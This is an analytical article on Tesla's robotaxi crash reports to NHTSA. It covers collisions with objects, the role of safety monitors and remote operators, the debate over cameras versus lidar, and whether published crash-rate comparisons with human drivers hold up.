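The parking-lot crash is the one a monitor would most likely have prevented, because the monitor might have seen the reversing car in time to stop the Tesla short of it. Even stopping might not have prevented the crash. In one report that Espeland quotes, an automated car stopped for a reversing vehicle in a parking lot. Its operator took over and backed away, but the other vehicle kept coming and hit the front of the car.

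Removing the monitors would therefore probably have little effect on how often crashes like these happen. But injuries per crash could fall after January 2026 even if the driving does not improve. The only person reported hurt in the six crashes was the monitor in the slip lane. That car had no passengers, so without a monitor, the same impact would have injured nobody inside it.

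## Crashes in which the Tesla hit an object or an animal

Tesla's software was driving in seven of the other eight crashes, and a remote operator was driving in the eighth. In each of the seven, the robotaxi ran into something. All seven cars had a monitor aboard, and three also had a passenger.

| Report | Month | Speed | Maneuver | Contact | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11687 | Sep 2025 | 6 mph | Left turn into a parking lot | Metal chain | 1 |
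| 11787 | Sep 2025 | 27 mph | Straight, braking | Dog, with front right bumper | 0 |
| 11986 | Oct 2025 | 18 mph | Straight, after a left turn | Trailer hitch, with side mirror | 0 |
| 13647 | Dec 2025 or Jan 2026 | 17 mph | Pulling over | Curb, with right rear tire | 1 |
| 13644 | Jan 2026 | 4 mph | Straight through a narrow gap | Parked tow truck, with left mirror | 1 |
| 13645 | Jan 2026 | 1 mph | Reversing | Electrical pole, with rear end | 0 |
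| 13646 | Jan 2026 | 2 mph | Reversing | Curb, with right rear tire | 0 |

Tesla reported no injuries in any of these crashes. It recorded property damage in all of them except the one with the dog, but the only damage it described was one punctured tire. The speeds and points of contact suggest scraped mirrors and scuffed bumpers, though that is a guess.

### The dog and the punctured tire

The dog crash happened at the highest speed of all 14, and is probably the one of these seven in which the software was least at fault. According to the narrative in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the robotaxi was approaching a green light in the center lane of a three-lane street, just after 1 p.m., when a dog ran into the intersection from the right. The car steered left and kept slowing as the dog approached. The bottom of the car's bumper hit the dog and pushed it into the path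 of a van. The dog reappeared behind the van, ran away from the street, then turned and ran back toward it.

A human driver might well have hit the dog too. A car at 27 mph covers about 40 feet a second, and people often need a second or more to start braking. Harder braking might have saved the dog, but at the risk of a rear-end crash. Tesla doesn't say how far away the dog was when it appeared, so outsiders can't tell whether the car had room to stop.

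The filing also shows that the "stopped" entry for this crash in the February file was Tesla's mistake, not Electrek's. Tesla kept the wrong code when it refiled the report in March 2026.

In the narrative that Alvarez reproduces, uneven pavement punctured the car's right rear tire. The car slowed to 18 mph while pulling over (the coded field lists 17), and the same tire touched the corner of a curb. The software began a "minimal risk condition maneuver", the industry's term for bringing a car to a safe stop when it can't continue the trip. Before Tesla released the narratives, Fortune (2026) described the crash as "a collision with a fixed object at 17 mph", which made it sound much more serious.

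If that account is complete, the road caused the problem and the car responded sensibly. But an attentive driver might have steered around pavement rough enough to puncture a tire. A photograph of the pavement would be more useful than the narrative for judging that. The car also hit a curb while pulling over, though the flat tire may have made it harder to steer accurately.

Alvarez dates this crash to January 2026, and Electrek dates it to December 2025. December is more likely, because Electrek's February list, compiled from NHTSA's file, already gave that month, and CBS News also dated the five newest crashes to December and January. The report number falls among those of four January crashes, but that shows only that Tesla filed the reports at about the same time.

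### Five objects the car should have cleared

The other five crashes look like software mistakes. In each one, the car moved into a stationary object. Tesla also reported that all five cars were within their operational design domain, meaning the conditions the system was designed to handle.

The crash into the chain happened at 1:25 a.m. The robotaxi waited in the center turn lane of a five-lane road until both oncoming lanes were clear, then turned left into a parking lot entrance and hit the chain, according to the filing in Platform Aeronaut. Tesla doesn't say whether the chain hung across the whole entrance or whether the car braked. On 20 March 2026, while preparing the report for release, Tesla mistakenly marked the air bags as deployed and the car as towed, but later corrected both entries.

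The October crash also happened at about 1:30 a.m. According to the filing in Platform Aeronaut, the car had turned onto a residential street and was passing a house with a dump trailer in the driveway. The trailer's gooseneck hitch, a raised coupling arm that extends well in front of the trailer, stuck out into the street and caught the car's mirror. Whoever parked the trailer there shares the blame, but this is still the most worrying of the five crashes because the car was going 18 mph. If the hitch had reached a foot or so farther into the street, it could have hit the body of the car at that speed.

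Tesla's entry for that crash still lists the robotaxi as towed, which is unlikely for a clipped mirror and probably another uncorrected mistake.

Two of the January crashes happened in the afternoon. In one, the robotaxi tried to pass between a heavy-duty tow truck and a car parked on opposite sides of a street, and its left mirror touched the truck's bed, according to Platform Aeronaut. In the other, the robotaxi encountered a blocked alley and backed into a wooden electrical pole, according to a separate filing in Platform Aeronaut. The curb scrape in the parking space happened at 2:23 a.m.

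Electrek concluded that the software has trouble detecting "smaller or unusual obstacles, particularly while reversing". That fits the chain, the hitch and the curb, but tow trucks and electrical poles are neither small nor unusual. The software had probably detected the tow truck, because it was steering the car between the truck and another vehicle at walking pace. If so, it misjudged the width of the gap, perhaps by only an inch or two. It could have failed to detect the pole or misjudged the distance to it.

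Two reversing crashes out of 14 is also a lot for an automated car, since the other vehicle hit the automated one in nearly all the backing crashes that Espeland counted. The comparison is rough because Espeland's backing category may leave out some contacts with fixed objects, and two crashes could be due to chance.

Privately owned Teslas hit similar things at parking speed. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes an investigation of Actually Smart Summon, a Level 2 feature that lets an owner move the car around a parking lot from a phone. The agency counted 97 crashes, none with injuries, most often into parking gates, adjacent parked vehicles and short bollards. It closed the investigation because such incidents were rare and minor, but it did not rule out a defect.

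Owners of the 2026 Model Y, the same model as the robotaxis, have reported similar crashes. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11708476*, an owner reports that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) reversed out of a parking space into a low barrier, making contact near the car's right rear wheel. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11697190*, an owner blames a software error for a long scrape against a garbage truck. These accounts are unverified, and the robotaxis may run different software, but the complaints make bad luck a less likely explanation for the Austin crashes.

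### Would other sensors have prevented these crashes?

Tesla's software drives using cameras. Critics argue that the cars also need sensors that measure distance directly, whether lidar (which uses laser pulses), radar (radio waves) or the ultrasonic sensors (echoes of sound) that serve as parking aids on many ordinary cars. Electrek suspected that ultrasonic sensors and radar could have helped in the Austin crashes. ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report* went further, claiming that Tesla's cameras "simply cannot reliably resolve thin, suspended metal barriers" and citing the crash into a chain in Austin and a similar one in Dallas.

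The physical reasoning is sound. A camera records an image, and software has to work out distances from it, for example from how objects shift between frames. A thin chain at night may occupy only a few dim pixels, which makes its distance hard to work out. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less. Three of the five crashes happened between 1 and 3 a.m., but nobody outside Tesla knows how much of the fleet's driving takes place during those hours.

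Different sensors would have helped in different crashes. Ultrasonic sensors are well suited to detecting the pole, because they are designed to warn of a large object right behind a slow car. They probably would not have helped with the hitch, which was at mirror height and passed by the car at 18 mph. A curb can be too low for them to detect. Lidar might have measured the gap beside the tow truck more accurately, but the amount of room the car left would still have depended on its software.

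The crash reports contain no sensor data, so all of this is inference. The cameras may have failed to detect the chain, or the software may have detected something and classified it as harmless. In the second case, another sensor might not have changed the outcome.

Waymo's cars have hit chains even though they carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers the software in 1,212 vehicles. It cites 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributed them to how its system detected or responded to the objects, without separating the two. Its only remedy was a software update, which it finished installing on 26 December 2024 and said "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

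Waymo's cars have hit objects similar to those Tesla's cars hit. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* lists collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. A 2024 Waymo recall followed a collision with a utility pole, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). In May 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was in a 1 mph collision with a stopped pickup truck and its flatbed trailer while maneuvering from behind them, a filing in Platform Aeronaut shows.

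Waymo's cars kept hitting chains after the update. The company reported at least six such collisions between April and September 2025, in Phoenix, Tempe, Los Angeles and Austin. In Platform Aeronaut's record, the Phoenix crash was almost identical to Tesla's, with the car turning left into a parking lot at 5 mph and hitting a chain hanging across the entrance. The Austin crash happened in the same month as Tesla's, at 8 mph in mid-morning, according to Platform Aeronaut.

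So lidar is not enough to prevent these crashes, but it may still make them rarer. Waymo's fleet drives many times farther than Tesla's, so it would hit more chains even if each car were much better at avoiding them. One chain strike in Austin is not enough to work out a rate for Tesla. Even with the Dallas crash added, there is too little evidence to support ArenaEV's claim, because two collisions show only that Tesla's cars sometimes fail to stop for a chain, not that the cameras can't see one.

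NHTSA has separately raised the concern that Tesla's cameras perform much worse in glare or when something in the air obscures the view. The Austin reports don't fit that pattern, since Tesla recorded clear, cloudy or partly cloudy weather for all five crashes and didn't mention glare in any of the narratives.

Tesla has treated similar contacts in its private cars as a software problem. During the Summon investigation, it sent owners six updates, including one in February 2025 that improved how the cars reconstruct nearby objects and another in November that added detections from a second neural network. Both reversing crashes in Austin happened after those updates, though it isn't public whether the robotaxis had the same improvements. The missing sensors may partly explain why the cars hit the chain and the pole, but they are less likely to explain the contacts with the curb and the hitch.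 Camera footage and a log of what the software detected would show whether Tesla needs better sensors or needs to make better use of the ones it has.

### Why the monitors did not stop the cars

When the chain crash first appeared in NHTSA's file, in October 2025, Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* described the monitor as having "a finger on a kill switch". This suggests that the monitor should have been able to prevent any collision with a stationary object. The narratives of these seven crashes do not mention any action by the monitor, so the reasons the crashes weren't prevented can only be inferred from the speed, the time of day and the point of contact.

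Tesla doesn't publish how long a monitor takes to notice a hazard, realize that the car won't avoid it and press the button. If it takes a second and a half, the robotaxi would travel about 40 feet at the speed of the hitch crash, 13 feet at the speed of the chain crash and 2 feet at the speed of the pole crash before it began to brake.

The monitor probably had little chance of preventing the crash into the chain. The headlights would have pointed along the main road until the car turned, so the chain may have become visible only in the last car length or two. The crash into the hitch was even harder to prevent, because the monitor would have had to spot the hitch in the dark and judge from at least 40 feet away that the mirror wouldn't clear it.

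When the car reversed, a monitor in the front passenger seat was facing away from the direction of travel. The curb was low and beside the right rear wheel, so even someone who turned around would have had trouble seeing it. NHTSA found a similar problem with Summon, whose users had crashes when the app did not give them a full view around the car, including when the car reversed near an obstacle or a curb. The crash into the pole is harder to excuse because the pole was tall, it was daylight, and at 1 mph a monitor who looked back as the car started to reverse would probably have had time to stop it.

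The monitor had the best chance to intervene in the tow truck crash, because the car was crawling toward an obviously tight gap in the middle of the afternoon. But the left mirror is across the car from the passenger seat, so a gap of an inch or two is very hard to judge from there. The monitor had also presumably seen the software get through many tight gaps, and stopping at every one would have made the service unworkable.

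A stop button was of little use in the remaining two crashes. In one, the car was already braking for the dog. In the other, the car needed to get out of traffic after the puncture, and stopping in its lane would have kept it there.

These explanations depend on the monitor having been in the passenger seat. The monitor's seat isn't recorded in the narratives, and by the time of these crashes some monitors sat in the driver's seat. A monitor in the driver's seat would have had a brake pedal and a close view of the left mirror, so the tow truck crash would then look more like a lapse of attention.

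Such lapses are common among people who supervise automation, even when they have full controls. In a 2024 analysis of crashes involving Autopilot, NHTSA found that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the crash in 59 of 109 cases. In 82% of 135 incidents, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. The analysis covered private drivers and left out those who reacted in time to avoid a crash. Tesla's monitors should do better because they are paid to watch the road, but they too spend long periods with nothing to do.

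The reports also leave out crashes that the Austin monitors prevented, because NHTSA doesn't collect near-misses. Thin objects, low objects and objects behind the car may therefore be common in the list partly because monitors are least likely to see them.

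## Crashes while a remote operator was driving

In two of the first 15 crashes that Tesla reported from Austin, an employee was driving the robotaxi remotely. The first happened in July 2025 and is listed last among the 14 crashes in the February file. The second happened in January 2026 but did not appear in the public data until March.

### The fence and the barricade

In the July crash, report 11459, a robotaxi had stopped on the right side of a street and would not move forward. The monitor asked Tesla's remote staff for help, according to Electrek. In *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, a TechCrunch article, O'Kane (2026) quotes Tesla as saying that a remote operator then took control, "gradually increased vehicle speed" and turned left toward the far side of the street. The car went up the curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.

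Tesla does not explain the operator's mistake. The operator may have been trying to turn the car around or get past something in front of it, and may have misjudged the space or seen the curb too late.

Tesla recorded a minor injury without hospitalization. The published versions of its narrative don't identify the injured person, but WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* says it was the safety monitor. This is almost certainly right, because the car had no passengers and hit no other vehicle, and Tesla mentions no bystander. The only other person reported hurt in the 14 crashes was the monitor in the slip-lane crash, so both injured people were Tesla employees.

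The January crash, report 14043, happened at 3:44 a.m. The monitor asked for navigation help, and an operator took over while the car was stopped. The operator drove straight ahead into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the front left fender and tire, according to the filing in Platform Aeronaut. The car had no passengers, and Tesla reported no injuries.

### Advising a car and driving it

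Remote staff at most companies advise cars but do not drive them. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its remote specialists to the dispatchers who support human truckers. A truck that meets an unusual road closure can request advice from a specialist, but the truck's software determines whether and how to follow it. The specialist cannot steer, brake or accelerate. A 2023 industry guideline also limits remote assistance to information and advice, and leaves the driving to the software.

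The difference between advising a car and driving it remotely matters most when the remote operator makes a mistake or sees an outdated picture. A car that receives advice still monitors the road and can wait or reject the suggestion. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. When a person drives remotely, any delay in the connection also delays the steering and braking.

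Aurora was answering Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who wrote to seven companies in February 2026 about their remote staff. Tesla's reply, dated 26 March, described much wider powers for its operators. They can advise the car, change its path or move it a short distance forward or back. As a "last resort", they can also drive it. An operator can take control only at 2 mph or less and cannot go faster than 10 mph. The software must also grant access, after checks on the connection and the state of the car.

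Tesla justified remote driving by saying that an operator can quickly move a car out of a "compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. The argument is reasonable, since a stranded robotaxi can block an ambulance, and driving it slowly to the side of the road may be safer than leaving it there.

But both Austin crashes happened below 10 mph, so the speed limit would not have prevented either one. Tesla didn't say whether the limit already applied in July 2025. A low limit makes crashes less severe, but a car that climbs a curb at 8 mph can still badly injure a pedestrian. Tesla also didn't say whether its software can brake for an obstacle while an operator is driving. If it can, it didn't prevent either crash.

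In its letter of 17 February, Waymo said it had never used remote driving. Its assistants respond to requests from the cars, usually within seconds, and then move on to another car. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, too few to watch every car continuously.

Waymo has one tool that resembles remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder. The car moves a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo wrote that it had never used the tool outside training. WIRED counts this as remote driving, but Waymo does not. The tool is much more limited than what Tesla allows, and a car at 2 mph has a twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 10 mph.

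Advice can also cause mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo's software could have rejected the advice but followed it, so keeping the software in charge does not guarantee that it will catch a person's mistake.

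Connection delay may have contributed to the Austin crashes, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla did not give Markey a figure for its connection, but Waymo reported a median of about 150 milliseconds each way from its American centers. A similar connection would add about 300 milliseconds to remote driving, because video has to reach the operator and the command has to travel back. A car at 9 mph moves about four feet in that time, and farther once the operator's reaction time is included. Noah Goodall, an independent researcher, told WIRED that the crashes raise questions about delay and about how much the operators can see.

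Markey had also asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla did not answer that question, although both Austin crashes had already happened, and cited trade secrets for what it left out. Waymo also withheld its answer as confidential. Yet in the same month as its letter, Tesla filed the unredacted barricade report with NHTSA. It is hard to see what secret Tesla still had to protect once it had decided to publish that account.

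### The tree stump and two more crashes

Remote-driving crashes continued after Tesla began running cars without monitors. In May 2026, a robotaxi stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston. While a remote operator was driving it out, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. The filing in Platform Aeronaut, report 15395, lists property damage and no passengers.

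Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* reports that Tesla entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)" as the operator type, for the first time in any of its robotaxi reports. That code doesn't prove someone was driving remotely, because under NHTSA's data dictionary it also covers a person who only gives assistance. In the narrative, which is better evidence, Tesla wrote that the operator "continued to recover the vehicle" and then made contact with the stump, which sounds like driving.

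The Houston car was probably empty. Unlike Tesla's Austin accounts, its narrative of this crash doesn't mention a monitor, and Tesla did not choose the code for both an in-car and a remote operator.

By late November, Brad Munchen, who writes the newsletter Motorhead, had counted five crashes with a remote operator driving (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). In four of them, the robotaxi had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. Tesla gave no reason for the takeover in the fifth. Munchen found two reports in which Tesla had not entered a remote operator in the coded field. Those must be the two Austin reports, since the Houston report was the first with that code. Tesla therefore seems to have used the code consistently since May.

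Munchen also found no crash with a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. This supports those companies' statements that they don't drive their cars remotely. It does not measure the risk of advice from their remote assistants, because a company could describe a crash accurately without mentioning the advice given before it.

### Why the reports list the software as engaged

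Tesla reported its automated driving system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes. Under the 30-second rule, that entry is correct for a car driven by a remote operator if the software was on at any point within 30 seconds before impact.

The operator entry in the barricade report is harder to defend. Tesla chose "None", as it did for the curb scrape, but its own narrative of the barricade crash describes a person driving.

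These two entries misled people who tried to interpret the crash before Tesla released the narrative, since nothing in the coded fields indicated that a person had been driving. OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi AI System Involved in Multiple Low-Speed Crashes* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, counted the crash in March as the fifteenth and attributed it to the driving system.

The mistake has a large effect because the list is so short. Tesla's codes record contact with a fixed object, a pole or a tree in six of the first 15 crashes, but the software was driving in only four of those six. Researchers can correct the mistake once they have readable narratives. In the NHTSA study that Espeland presented, analysts separately noted whether the automated system was still engaged at the time of the crash.

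An assessment of the service should still include the remote-driving crashes. The operator steered the July car into the fence, but was driving only because the software had failed to move the car. Someone standing beside the fence would have been in just as much danger if the software had been driving.

Munchen sees the five crashes as a reason to question Tesla's claim to have a Level 4 system, but accepts that they don't disqualify the system. A Level 4 system must be able to stop safely without human help. A car that stops and waits for an operator may have done that, provided it stopped somewhere safe. The crashes are stronger evidence that Tesla's service still needs people to finish some of the driving.

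The 30-second window could also leave out some remote-driving crashes. At 10 mph, a car travels 440 feet in 30 seconds. If an operator drove farther than that before hitting something, the software might have been off for the whole window, and Tesla could argue that it had nothing to report. But if Tesla treats the software as engaged whenever an operator is driving, it would report the crash anyway. Tesla did report the Houston crash, even though the slow recovery there may well have lasted longer than 30 seconds.

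### Why nobody outside Tesla can calculate a rate

Tesla has not published how many times remote operators have driven the cars, so outsiders cannot calculate how often remote driving ends in a crash. Five crashes in 50 drives would be an alarming rate of one in ten, while five in 5,000 would be one in a thousand.

Electrek acknowledged that no rate could be calculated, but added that every remote intervention in a crash report had ended in a collision. That would be true however good the operators were, because an operator who gets a car out of a dead end without hitting anything has no crash to report. The single crash in Houston, where Tesla had only three active cars, can't establish how often the cars need rescuing or how badly the rescues go, though Electrek took it as a sign of both.

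All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. Markey's office called Tesla's silence "especially concerning" because its operators can drive the cars. Waymo argued that the number of requests would reveal little about its software, because the cars resolve most of them before an assistant answers. May Mobility, which also runs automated cars, objected that companies measure interventions differently, so the numbers could mislead. Both are fair objections to comparing companies by their requests for advice, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold how many times an operator drove a car, which is fairly clear to count.

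Tesla should be able to produce that number easily. It told Markey that it logs every remote action and audits a selection of sessions each week. The distance operators drove would also be useful, since moving a car ten feet to a curb is much easier than driving it through a construction site.

### Who calls for help when the car is empty?

In both Austin crashes, the monitor requested the remote operator's help. According to Tesla's letter, the software or a rider can also request it. Neither car had a rider, so without a monitor, only the software could have done so.

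To request help, the software has to recognize that it is stuck, which may be hard if it got stuck by misunderstanding the scene. A monitor can see within a minute that a car is going nowhere. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a car at will, so a car that doesn't send a request could sit unnoticed unless other staff are tracking the fleet. In July, Tesla recorded only the monitor's request for help, and it isn't public whether the software had also sent one.

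The Houston crash suggests that Tesla can arrange remote help without a monitor in the car. If the car was empty, as seems likely, either the software requested help or someone at Tesla noticed that the car had stopped. Tesla's narrative doesn't identify who or what requested help, or how long the car waited.

A monitor could also have stopped an operator who was about to hit something, but neither monitor did so in time. O'Kane says both monitors were behind the wheel, while WIRED says they were in the passenger seats. WIRED is probably right about the July crash, because Tesla did not start moving monitors to the driver's seat until September. At 8 mph, the car would have crossed an ordinary two-lane street in two or three seconds, leaving a monitor with a stop button little time to notice the operator's mistake. The barricade was straight ahead, so the second monitor may have had longer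 to react, especially if they were in the driver's seat with a brake pedal.

Removing the monitor therefore takes away a safeguard that had already failed twice, though it may have worked on other occasions that produced no report. It also takes away an alternative to remote driving, since a monitor can move to the driver's seat and drive a stuck car, as one did in the middle of an Austin road in the service's early days. With nobody in the car, Tesla has to rely on advice, a remote driver or an employee sent to the scene, so remote operators will probably drive a larger share of stuck cars, relying entirely on the cameras.

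## The crash rate and what it can be compared with

In February 2026, several news outlets reported that Tesla's robotaxis were crashing four times as often as human drivers. The claim came from Electrek, which divided an estimated 800,000 miles by the 14 reported crashes and got one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's Vehicle Safety Report gives the average American driver one minor collision every 229,000 miles, or four times as far. Electrek also cited a national average of about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, and concluded that the robotaxis crashed about eight times as often as people do. (The exact ratio is closer to nine.)

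Other articles soon repeated the figures. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, repeated the 57,000-mile rate on 18 February. Eight days later, Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, presented the ratio as a measure of how well the cars drive. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) used the same ratio but warned that Tesla had not confirmed the 800,000 miles.

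Electrek's arithmetic is correct, but the distance it used is a guess. Both figures for human drivers also leave out many of the light contacts that Tesla has to report when a robotaxi is involved.

### How far the cars had driven

Electrek took the distance from a Tesla chart of cumulative paid miles, which it read twice with different results. In January, Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* put the total at about 500,000 miles as of November 2025. In February, Electrek put the total through November at roughly 700,000 miles and added 100,000 for the weeks to mid-January. The second reading is hard to reconcile with the figure Tesla gave on 28 January, which was more than 600,000 paid miles to date, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026). If the total was only just above 600,000, the rate was about one crash per 43,000 miles.

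The choice of reading also determines whether the cars appear to have been getting worse, as Electrek claimed in February. If they had driven 700,000 miles by the end of November, their first nine crashes came at a rate of one per 78,000 miles and the next five at one per 20,000, an alarming increase. If they had driven 500,000 miles by then and 800,000 by mid-January, the rate barely changed, from about one per 56,000 miles for the first nine crashes to one per 60,000 for the next five. Electrek's published rates improved slightly, from one per 55,000 miles in January to one per 57,000 in February.

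The chart may cover two services, which is a bigger problem. Tesla also sells rides under the Robotaxi name in the San Francisco Bay Area, where an employee sits in the driver's seat and supervises a Level 2 system. None of the 14 crashes happened there. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) shows the chart beside a table of cities that includes the Bay Area, and Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists the Bay Area among seven metropolitan areas where Robotaxi is live. Neither update defines a paid mile or breaks the total down by city.

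The chart seems to include the Bay Area. On 22 October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, told investors that the Austin fleet had covered more than 250,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat, according to The Motley Fool's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). To reach 500,000 by the end of November, the cars would have had to drive another 250,000 miles in 39 days. By an outside count, Austin had 29 robotaxis at the start of December, so each would have averaged about 220 paid miles a day. Reaching 700,000 would have required about 400 miles a day from each car, or 20 hours at 20 mph with a paying rider aboard.

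Even if the outside count missed a third of the cars, that is a lot of paid driving for a service that was often unavailable. Trips in the Bay Area would explain the difference. In January, Musk said Tesla was operating 500 robotaxis across Austin and San Francisco (Fortune, 2026). A few weeks later, Electrek put the active Austin fleet at roughly 42 cars. Most of the paid miles could therefore have been driven in California.

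"Paid miles" presumably also leaves out driving without a paying rider, such as trips to a pickup point, though Tesla's updates don't confirm this. Elluswamy's figures support that reading. He said the Bay Area cars had driven more than a million miles by October, but Tesla reported only about 600,000 paid miles three months later. So even if the chart covers the Bay Area, it can't include all the miles the cars drove there.

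Leaving out the miles from empty trips raises the crash rate, because crashes on those trips still count. At least six of the 14 crashes happened with no passengers aboard, and at least four happened with passengers. If paid miles cover only driving with riders, four to eight crashes happened on those miles, or one per 100,000 to 200,000 miles using Electrek's distance.

Including Bay Area miles makes the Austin cars look safer than they were, while leaving out empty miles makes them look more dangerous. Nobody outside Tesla can say how nearly these two errors cancel out.

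Elluswamy's figure of 250,000 miles is a better starting point than the chart because it covers only Austin and he did not limit it to paid trips, though it may leave out trips with the monitor in the driver's seat. By the day he gave it, at least seven of the 14 crashes had happened, three in July and four in September. That is about one crash per 36,000 miles. The cars had averaged about 2,000 miles a day since the launch. If they kept that pace from then on, they would have reached about 420,000 miles by mid-January. If they doubled it, they would have reached about 600,000.

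A total of 500,000 miles is therefore a reasonable estimate for Austin, and it also gives one crash per 36,000 miles. Electrek's estimate of the distance was probably too high, which would make Tesla's crash rate look too low.

### How much of the rate could be luck

Fourteen crashes is a small number to base a rate on. If the same cars drove the same distance again, they might have 10 or 18 crashes without driving any better or worse. The Poisson distribution is the usual way to describe this variation. It assumes that crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the expected number of crashes is λ, the probability of exactly k crashes is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!.

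This formula gives the range of expected numbers compatible with 14 crashes. If the expected number were 7.7, the cars would have 14 or more crashes only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 23.5, they would have 14 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. These two values are the ends of the 95% interval, which over 800,000 miles corresponds to a rate between one crash per 34,000 miles and one per 105,000.

The table below gives the same calculation for other crash counts and distances. The rows with eight crashes include only the seven in which the Tesla ran into something while its software was driving and the one in which a remote operator was driving.

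| Crashes counted | Distance in miles | Miles per crash | 95% interval, miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| All 14 | 500,000 | 36,000 | 21,000 to 65,000 |
| 8 | 800,000 | 100,000 | 51,000 to 232,000 |
| 8 | 500,000 | 62,500 | 32,000 to 145,000 |
| 7, to 22 October 2025 | 250,000 | 36,000 | 17,000 to 89,000 |

With eight crashes over 800,000 miles, the interval just reaches Tesla's figure for human drivers of 229,000 miles per crash. The human figure includes collisions that were somebody else's fault, so this overlap doesn't justify concluding that the robotaxis might be as good as people. A comparison that leaves out the six crashes in which another road user hit the Tesla must also leave out the equivalent collisions from the human figure, and Tesla doesn't publish the numbers needed to do that.

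The intervals account only for chance, not for an error in the distance or for crashes missing from the file, such as the January barricade crash. They would also be wider if crashes came in clusters, for example after a bad software update.

Luck is still a poor explanation for the gap in the headlines. A driver who averages one minor collision every 229,000 miles would expect about 3.5 in 800,000 miles, and the chance of having 14 or more is less than 1 in 50,000. But a "crash" in Tesla's robotaxi reports probably doesn't mean the same thing as a "minor collision" in its safety report. If it did, the robotaxis would almost certainly be worse than the average driver, given Electrek's distance.

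### What Tesla counts as a minor collision

Tesla derived its U.S. figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles from an estimate of major collisions, not from a national count of minor ones. It divided the total distance that Americans drive by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed away, which gave one major collision per 699,000 miles. It then assumed that all drivers have the same ratio of minor to major collisions as Tesla customers driving manually. The two published figures imply a ratio of about three to one.

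The figure of 229,000 miles is an estimate for all American drivers, scaled with data from Tesla owners. Tesla acknowledges that its adjustments could introduce bias. EVXL wrongly described the figure as the record of the average Tesla driver.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting its application for approval in Europe, describes low-severity collisions as "near-deploy events" of the restraints control module, the computer that triggers the air bags. If "minor collision" means the same thing in the Vehicle Safety Report, Tesla counts a contact only if it comes fairly close to setting off an air bag.

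Many of the Austin crashes would fall far short of that. A tire touching a curb at 2 mph or a mirror brushing a parked tow truck doesn't bring an air bag close to firing. The two July crashes that hurt monitors might qualify. If three of the 14 crashes qualified, the robotaxis would have had one minor collision per 267,000 miles, based on Electrek's mileage figure, which is slightly better than the human rate. If six qualified, the rate would be one per 133,000 miles, which is clearly worse. Tesla must have the sensor data to settle this, but outsiders have only the speeds and the short narratives.

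The type of road matters too, because the robotaxis drove mostly on city streets, where people crash more often per mile than on highways. Philip Koopman, a researcher on automated vehicle safety, examined Tesla's statistics when the company released them in November 2025. He reports in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla puts the average driver at one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. If minor collisions follow the same pattern, the human figure for non-highway roads is about 165,000 miles per minor collision rather than 229,000. That would reduce the gap in the headline from four times to about three.

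Koopman also objects that the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that a new Model Y has, which makes the national average easy for a robotaxi to beat. Tesla reports about 5 million miles per major collision for people driving its cars with those features switched on, compared with a national average of 1.5 million. Tesla's customers may be safer drivers for other reasons, such as age or where they live. Comparing robotaxis with people driving new Teslas would probably still make the robotaxis look worse than the headline did.

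### The police-reported average

The "eight times" claim is more obviously flawed because it compares every crash Tesla had to report to NHTSA with only those human drivers' crashes that were reported to the police. A private driver who scraped a curb at 2 mph would probably not tell the police or an insurer.

Official estimates allow a partial correction for this. In explaining its method, Tesla cites NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, and notes that property-damage crashes made up about 72% of the police-reported total in 2023. These figures imply about 2.2 crashes for every one the police record, which lowers the human figure from 500,000 miles per crash to about 226,000. Electrek made a similar adjustment in January and got about 200,000, but in February it went back to the police-reported figure for its "eight times"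 claim.

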